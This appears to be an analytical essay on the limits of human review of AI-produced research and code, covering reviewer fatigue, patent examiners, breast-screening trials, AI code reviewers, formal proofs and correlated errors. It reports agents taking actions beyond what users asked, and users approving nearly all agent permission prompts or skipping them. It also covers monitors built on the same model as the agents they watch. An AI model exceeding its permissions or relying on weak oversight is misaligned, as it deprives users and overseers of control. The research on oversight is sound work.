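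In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. If only the code is available, a referee can read the program but can't see how many failed attempts came before the reported success.

### A forecast of a 30,000-fold gap

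Mo also forecasts that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The calculation starts from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four. Five years allow 8 full doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one, which gives factors of 256 and 32,768. Mo assumes that human capacity for verification stays constant.

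The main problem is that task length doesn't measure the number of results. An agent that moves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks has not produced eight times as many findings. Counts of output have grown much more slowly than task length. The table shows what would happen if recent growth continued for five years, including partial doublings and assuming the company's code figures cover about 14 months.

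| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task length, doubling every 4 months | 8-fold | 33,000-fold |
| Task length, doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |
| Pull requests at the company He's team studied | 2.6-fold | 130-fold |
| Pull requests per reviewer at that company | 1.9-fold | about 20-fold |
| ICLR submissions, 2024 to 2026 | 1.6-fold | 12-fold |
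| NeurIPS submissions, 2024 to 2025 | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |

None of these is a good prediction, since few trends this steep last five years. But they show that task length greatly overstates how fast the reviewing load has grown so far. It is also wrong to assume that human capacity is constant, since NeurIPS increased its number of reviewers about 14-fold in eleven years.

The forecast looks less absurd for a single, highly automated laboratory, because a company that controls its own agents can increase its output much faster than a research community can. Anthropic's daily merges rose roughly sevenfold between May and early September 2026, which was faster than even Mo's steeper trend, although a merged change is not a scientific finding.

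Longer tasks could also take longer to check. If review time grew in proportion to task length, the reviewing load could grow as fast as Mo suggests even if the number of results did not rise. The April study is evidence against strict proportionality, because its researchers could understand a method quickly even though it took agents days of work to produce. How review time changes with task length in general is unknown. Measuring task length is also becoming a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

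### Does computing power limit the number of experiments?

AI experiments need computing power as well as ideas. In March 2024, interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much intellectual labour. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still take time to run on a limited supply of chips.

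Interviews with five people recruited through the interviewers' own contacts are weak evidence for any particular number, but computing power does limit how many large experiments a laboratory can run. If a training run occupies 10,000 graphics processors for a month, a laboratory with 10,000 processors can do only twelve a year, so people have time to examine each one at length.

The interviewed researchers said that small experiments, by contrast, are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. Agents now write code cheaply. A method in the August study took about half an hour to train on one processor, so 10,000 processors could train about 480,000 such methods in a day. Reviewing each for 30 minutes would take about 240,000 hours. Limits on computing power therefore do little to keep the number of small experiments within what people can review.

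Some techniques work only on large models and others only on small ones, as the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 may illustrate. A laboratory that wants to use a method in its main model therefore has to test it at a larger scale first. It can afford only a few such tests, which limits how many methods matter. People can then concentrate on the methods that reach this stage, as they do with the retested hits in a drug screen.

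In most other sciences, physical processes limit how quickly ideas can be tested. *Conjecture Machines* argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to generate but not to validate, since cells and chemical reactions still take time. Google DeepMind makes some of these agents, so it has an interest in presenting ideas as abundant, but the point about cells and chemicals is hard to dispute. Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a formal proof. Even there, Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

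One of its examples shows how physical tests can preserve human attention to each result. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates, and a Google DeepMind agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped, but neither of Peltz's did. An agent could have listed 300 candidates for little more money, but a laboratory with room for five would still have tested only five. Someone would have had to choose those five, and each would have received as much care as before.

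## How much does checking worsen when each item gets less time?

Shortening reviews does little harm if reviewers had time to spare, but a lot of harm if the errors take longer to find than the time left. The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from patent examiners, who granted considerably more patents when they had about half as long for each application. Reviewers also miss errors for reasons unrelated to time pressure, such as errors being rare, and these reasons may matter more for people who supervise AI agents.

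### A simple detection curve

A simple formula illustrates how the detection rate d, the share of existing errors that a check finds, might depend on the time t spent on each result:

d(t) = 1 − exp(−t / T)

T is a time scale that is shorter for obvious errors and longer for subtle ones. The formula describes a reviewer who has the same chance of spotting a remaining error in every minute of reading. If T is 10 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in 10 minutes, 86% in 20 and 95% in 30. Real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly.

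Suppose 5% of results contain an error at the organisation whose weekly output rose from 400 results to 4,000. With 30 minutes for each of the 400 results, reviewers catch about 19 of the 20 errors and miss 1. With 4.5 minutes for each of the 4,000, they catch about 72 of the 200 errors and miss 128. If they reject every result in which they find an error, the share of accepted results that are wrong rises from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 31.

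Most of the additional missed errors come from spending less time checking each item. If reviewers still caught 95% of errors, they would have missed only 10 after the tenfold rise in volume.

Here, the numbers of caught and escaped errors both rise. Naito calculates the number of escaped errors as volume × error rate × (1 − d), where d is the share of errors caught, and points out that institutions observe only the errors they catch. A manager who tracked caught errors would see the number nearly quadruple and might conclude that review had improved.

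The outcome depends heavily on T:

| T | Caught in 30 minutes | Escapes from 400 results | Caught in 4.5 minutes | Escapes from 4,000 results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | nearly 100% | 0 | 89% | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 95% | 1 | 36% | 128 |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 7 | 14% | 172 |

The formula also leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand a result before finding errors in it. Without that start-up time, a quick look at every result always catches more errors than longer reviews of only some. Spending 30 minutes on each of 600 results and ignoring the other 3,400 would catch about 29 errors instead of 72. But if understanding each result takes the first four minutes of its review, the quick look catches only about 10 errors, and the 600 longer reviews catch about 28.

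### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office search for earlier inventions and decide whether the one in the application is new and not obvious. The office allots hours for each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, it falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2.

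In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared examiners with themselves at earlier grades, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners probably did not receive better applications.

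Patent examiners granted patents 10 to 19 percentage points more often at grade 14 than at grade 7, where they get more time per application. The average grant rate was 68%. The 10-point estimate adjusts for years of experience. Based on the 19-point estimate, about 46 of every 100 applications would end without a patent if all examiners had grade 7 hours, and about 28 would if all had grade 14 hours. The effect is in the same direction as in the small experiment where radiologists read at double speed.

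Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. They supplied a smaller share of the earlier work cited in each patent, down 2 to 5 percentage points from an average of 55%, with applicants supplying the rest. The share of rejections that were for obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points. These rejections take especially long to write because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents.

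To test whether the extra patents were sound, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44% of these patents were also granted in both places, but the rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by grade 14 examiners than for those granted by grade 7 examiners. Only a minority of the grade 14 patents were extra grants, so those must have been much weaker than the rest to lower the rate that much. The foreign offices can be wrong too, so this doesn't show how many of the extra patents were invalid.

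Promotion brings other changes besides less time. At the last two steps, examiners gain authority to sign off on their own decisions, and they might grant more because nobody is checking. But grant rates also jumped at earlier promotions, which bring no such authority. They tended to drift down again within a grade, even though pay kept rising. This pattern suggests that examiners were learning to cope with shorter allotments rather than that they had stopped trying, although supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at every step. The hours the office allots may also differ from the hours examiners spend.

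A US patent examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application must grant the patent, so a lack of time mostly leads to wrongful approvals. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by examiners who were short of time. The opposite may happen in an open-source project, where a change that no maintainer reads usually stays out of the code. Jotwell also cites a later estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal costs.

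### How fast can people read code?

Software engineers usually measure reviewing speed in lines of code per hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which they log every defect and the time they spend on each step. The logs include defects found only after the review, so Kemerer and Paulk could estimate what share each review had caught.

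Slower reviews caught a larger share of defects, even after the researchers adjusted for each developer's ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs, but still missed many.

A study of reviews at Cisco, by a company that sells review software, set a higher limit. The advice in CMCrossroads is to review no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and it treats anything above 1,000 as a sign that the reviewer isn't really looking at the code. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But good code is quicker to read and has fewer defects, so this could happen even if fast reviewers missed nothing.

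At the company that set out to double its output, the recent median pull request had 61 changed lines. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take about 18 minutes. A reviewer with 4.5 minutes would have to read more than 800 lines an hour.

These speeds are only rough guides for reviewers today, though the finding that people catch less when they read faster is more likely to hold. The developers Kemerer and Paulk studied were checking their own small programs, so the reviews were not independent. Automated tools now catch many of the slips that older inspections recorded, and the remaining problems probably take longer to find, but a reviewer can also ask an AI tool to explain unfamiliar code.

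### Rare errors and long sessions

People also miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They could search for as long as they liked, but gave up sooner when they rarely found anything.

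Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them contained cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

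People's tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer reduces the benefit of more reliable AI but is unlikely to cancel it. On Wolfe's figures, if 10% of 10,000 images contained a tool, people would miss 160 of the 1,000 tools. If only 1% did, they would miss 30 of 100. Misses fall about fivefold when the number of tools falls tenfold. Searching a picture is very different from checking code or an experiment, so the exact percentages won't carry over.

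Long sessions can make detection worse as well. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in regular jumps, and had to report an occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

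Mackworth's task was monotonous, and each signal lasted only a moment. Code reviewers set their own pace and can reread a line, so they may tire more slowly, although CMCrossroads recommends stopping within an hour. Watching an AI agent for an afternoon and approving one action after another is much closer to Mackworth's task.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%, and the company hasn't explained the difference. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all commands.

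A better test is to plant a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, people who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to see the command late. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check prompts badly.

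People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants with ordinary permission prompts approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, so they blocked about 60%. Each participant saw seven such actions instead of one, which may have kept them more alert. The tasks and actions also differed between the experiments, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from how rare the bad actions were. The 13.6% figure is not a general estimate of how often people catch a bad action.

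Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 problem reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved actions that went through without a prompt and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information for the user to judge the action, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py doesn't show what the file will do. These reports cover only things that went wrong, so they can't show how often skipping the prompts causes harm.

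Users may keep approving an agent's actions without trusting it more. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that asking a person more often can make oversight worse. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 5 are dangerous. A filter sends the riskiest 50 to a person, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 80% of those, or about 3. If the person had to judge all 500 and so caught only 20% of the dangerous ones, they would catch just 1. These detection rates are invented, and the paper's own results come from modelling rather than from observing people.

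Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. These reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

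But the agents improved during those months, and better code should be approved more often. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because reviewers would also comment less if they found fewer faults.

### Checks that miss the point

People who make an effort to check can still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the tests supplied with the task. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could run their own tests and moved on when they were satisfied.

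They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had checked something beyond the supplied tests:

| What happened in the 43 failures | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a generic check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
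| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example, even many times, would not necessarily reveal the bug. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The simple detection curve is too optimistic here because it approaches 100% given enough time, while a reviewer who never thinks of the right test may stay well below that.

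Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More time probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because anyone who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it.

Choosing better checks seems to have helped more than adding checks. After participants saw how their code had done on the first three tasks, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, while the share who looked beyond the supplied tests stayed at about 91%. Some of this gain may have come from practice. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so this is at most a hint that alertness fades quickly.

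The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, so we can't infer from the 39% rate how often people catch real ones. The rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task. But experienced developers also rely heavily on tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

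Skill mattered in the experiment too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. If so, people could catch fewer defects even with the same time for each review. Dissanayake and colleagues found no clear link between experience with agents and success at catching defects, but a single session can't show whether people lose skill over years.

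## Can automated checks replace the missing human attention?

Software can take over much of the checking in fields where someone eventually learns which answers were wrong. The clearest case is breast screening, where software cut the number of readings by 44% in a large Swedish trial, with no sign that radiologists missed more cancers. The evidence is weaker for AI code reviewers and for AI-run research, where missed errors often go undiscovered. Automated checks are also less useful when they miss the same errors as the people they work with.

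### A randomised trial in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists consulted after reading the images without them.

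*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of readings and the number of cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

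| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
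| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its target because the whole interval is below the 20% limit, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

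The gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to patients. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have surfaced years later or never caused harm, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

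MASAI also combined two changes, removing most second readings and giving the remaining readers help. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so the first change alone would probably have lowered detection. Instead, detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, presumably because the scores and marks helped. A hospital that drops the second reader without providing that help can't expect the same result.

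Researchers could run this trial because they could find out who had cancer. Biopsies settled the cases that radiologists recalled, and following the women revealed cancers that screening had missed. The task and the version of the AI system also stayed the same throughout, and the same radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Even so, the final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. If a trial of an AI code reviewer took that long, the software would be out of use by the time the results came out.

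The results may not carry over to every hospital, because all the readings took place at one Swedish unit with mostly experienced radiologists. But *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar findings elsewhere. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at nearly the same recall rate. In Denmark, the reading workload fell by a third and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study assigned women at random.

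### How good are AI code reviewers?

With AI reviewers, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase doesn't show that the comments were correct, but Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

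Independent studies of other AI reviewers report much less flattering figures, partly because they use stricter definitions of success:

| Source | What counts as success | Share of AI comments or suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No engineer marked the finding incorrect | over 99% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 55% to 73% |
| Lin and colleagues | A developer who replied accepted the comment | 36% |
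| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested change reached the merged code | 17% |

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. Developers who replied to its comments rejected 56% of them. Of the comments about whether the code worked correctly, developers rejected 36% because the claim was invalid, for example a false alarm about a bug. Only 31,073 of 332,693 comments got a reply. If developers fixed valid problems without replying and replied mainly to dispute wrong comments, the acceptance rate across all comments would be far higher than among those with replies. It could also be lower, if developers ignored most of the useless comments. Acceptance had been rising when the data ended in September 2025.

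*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. That label is an unreliable sign of whether they accepted the advice. Developers had accepted it in 114 of 470 unresolved discussions, and anyone can click "resolve" to get rid of a comment they consider wrong.

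A review comment marked "resolved" may also describe a fault that is still there. Suppose a reviewer notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity. The programmer blocks negative numbers but forgets zero, then fixes that too, but later lets zero back in while editing another function. The comment can stay marked "resolved" throughout. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, simulated such histories with small programs. A rule that treats a comment as resolved once its lines have changed was wrong in 73% of the cases where the fault remained. Rerunning tests whenever relevant code changed caught 80% of faults that came back, while a check that stopped after its first success caught none. Real projects may have very different rates, but rerunning tests takes no human time.

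Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter test, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the change survived into the merged code. By that measure, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Part of this gap may exist because a human reviewer can often block a merge until the author responds, while an author can usually ignore a bot. Adopted AI suggestions also added more complexity and length to the code than adopted human ones did.

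None of these figures measures the share of bugs that AI reviewers detect. A reviewer could make only correct comments and still miss most bugs. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing about the missed bugs, and software has no equivalent of following up women after screening to find missed cases. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, which covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, comes closest to measuring outcomes. It found that reviews involving AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

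### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of automated check. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the ones before. If every step passes, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid, whether it came from a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI.

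In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Referees could never have read everything the agents produced, but they didn't have to, because a proof checker had verified the proof.

People still had to read the theorem, which is that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who heard only that Navier–Stokes had been solved might assume that this also happens without a force. That is a different theorem, and mathematicians released a heavily AI-assisted proof of it in November, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). A proof checker can confirm both theorems, but readers still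 have to work out which one answers their question.

The same problem arises with software. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, but formally requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect this omission. Formal proof still saves a lot of attention, since reading a short requirement is much less work than reading a long program, but an error in the requirement undermines every result that depends on it.

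One commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggested giving AI researchers a goal written in Lean, so that they couldn't cheat on the score. This could work for properties that people can define exactly. But there is no agreed formal definition of an honest AI system, so for much of alignment research the hard part would be writing the goal.

### When two checks miss the same errors

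Suppose a machine check catches 80% of errors and a human reviewer catches 60%. Out of 100 errors, the machine misses 20. If the reviewer catches 60% of those, 8 errors remain. But the errors a machine misses may also be harder for people to find. If the reviewer catches only 20% of them, 16 remain.

In the second case, the person can still catch 60% of all the errors, because they catch 56 of the 80 that the machine also catches. An organisation that measured each check separately would expect 8 errors to escape, but 16 would. To avoid this mistake, it has to test both checks on the same errors and count how many of the machine's misses the person catches.

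A human reviewer adds much more when their strengths differ from those of the automated check. If the check missed 20 errors and the person caught 18 of them, only 2 would escape, even if the person were poor at finding other errors. A second AI reviewer built on the same model may add little because it may miss the same errors as the first. Models from other companies have found serious bugs in code that Claude had already reviewed.

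### Correlated errors in alignment research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that shared errors could make automated alignment research dangerous. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment of an unsafe AI system, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

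Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about an AI system's behaviour in the real world. They expect AI mistakes on these tasks to be harder to catch than human ones. Some may be mistakes no human researcher would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

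Training on human approval could make this worse. Suppose reviewers can spot 60 of 100 errors, and training removes 54 of those but none of the 40 they can't see. Now 46 errors remain and reviewers catch 6, so their detection rate has fallen from 60% to 13%. The same 40 errors escape as before, so the research is no worse. But reviewers who find so few errors may conclude that hardly any are left.

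Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence when the studies share assumptions. If ten papers conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to about one in ten. AI agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, some of which may be hard to notice.

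In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Their argument isn't based on measurements, and nobody knows how strongly the errors of AI researchers are correlated. They acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

There is some evidence that reading more of the agents' work wouldn't solve the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions.

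### Can better tests or hostile agents help?

One answer is to automate only research that has a clear test. Chen and colleagues chose their ten alignment failures so that they could test each fix with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. The agents also couldn't change their short papers after seeing the results, so they couldn't invent a rationale to fit the score.

These measures don't remove the risk of shared errors. The monitor that read the agents' code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. People also had to decide whether the benchmarks measured the right thing. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

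Researchers could also show which projects rely on the same data or assumptions. In an online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter described building an interface to do this. If three projects used one faulty dataset, a reader could see that the fault affected all three. The commenter had not yet found a version they considered useful, and such an interface can list only the assumptions that someone has recognised.

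A more ambitious proposal is to have agents attack results. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported a change of almost zero.

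The results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95% confidence interval, converted to the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060. This range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. Still, a reader who saw only one report would not know that another reasonable analysis had given a different answer. An agent assigned to refute the first report could have supplied that other analysis.

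Fa and Culjak argue that every claim produced with an agent's help should come with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took so long, but agents have made them quick too. One system, POPPER, designs a series of tests that could each prove a hypothesis wrong, and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. Experts found that it did about as well as trained bioinformaticians in much less time. However, POPPER only analyses existing data, so it can't find flaws that only a new experiment would reveal.

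Hostile agents save the most attention when their objections are easy to verify. If an agent claims that a program crashes on a certain input, a person or another program can run it on that input to check. But judging an objection that a study used the wrong control group may take as much expertise as judging the study. A hostile agent built on the same model as the researcher may also share its blind spots, in which case the agent's failure to refute a result is weak evidence that the result is right.

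### Trusting the machine too much

People often check less well when a machine helps them, though the examples so far have assumed otherwise. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Reviewers with too much to check are in this position.

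Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British radiologists and other trained readers examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. If the same rates applied to the 20 errors that the machine missed, the number that people also missed would rise from about 6 to 12. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary practice could be much smaller.

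Wrong advice can do more damage than missing advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group's share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced group's fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In a separate trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training also reasoned less accurately when a chatbot gave them wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

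The MASAI trial suggests that over-reliance on a good system doesn't have to cancel its benefit. The radiologists already knew the AI's risk score when they looked at each mammogram, but they had not yet seen its marks, which may have helped them form their own opinion. Any harm from misplaced trust was too small to outweigh the benefit of the extra cancers they found.

People can also ignore a machine that is better than they are. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Combining human and machine checks doesn't guarantee a better result than using either alone.

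### The cost of false alarms

Every false alarm takes human time. American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, about 88% of its alerts were false, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The program still missed two thirds of cases.

Even a small rise in false alarms can cancel the time that AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates what would happen if AI replaced one of the two readers in Norway's breast screening programme. It assumes that a reading takes one minute and that examining a woman recalled after screening takes an hour. Halving the readings would save the work of 3.3 full-time radiologists, but if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would require about 4.6. On these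 assumptions, the saving disappears once the recall rate reaches about 4.9%.

MASAI was far from that point. At the Norwegian times per reading and per recall, its 48,444 fewer readings would have saved about 800 hours, and its 83 additional recalls would have taken 83 hours.

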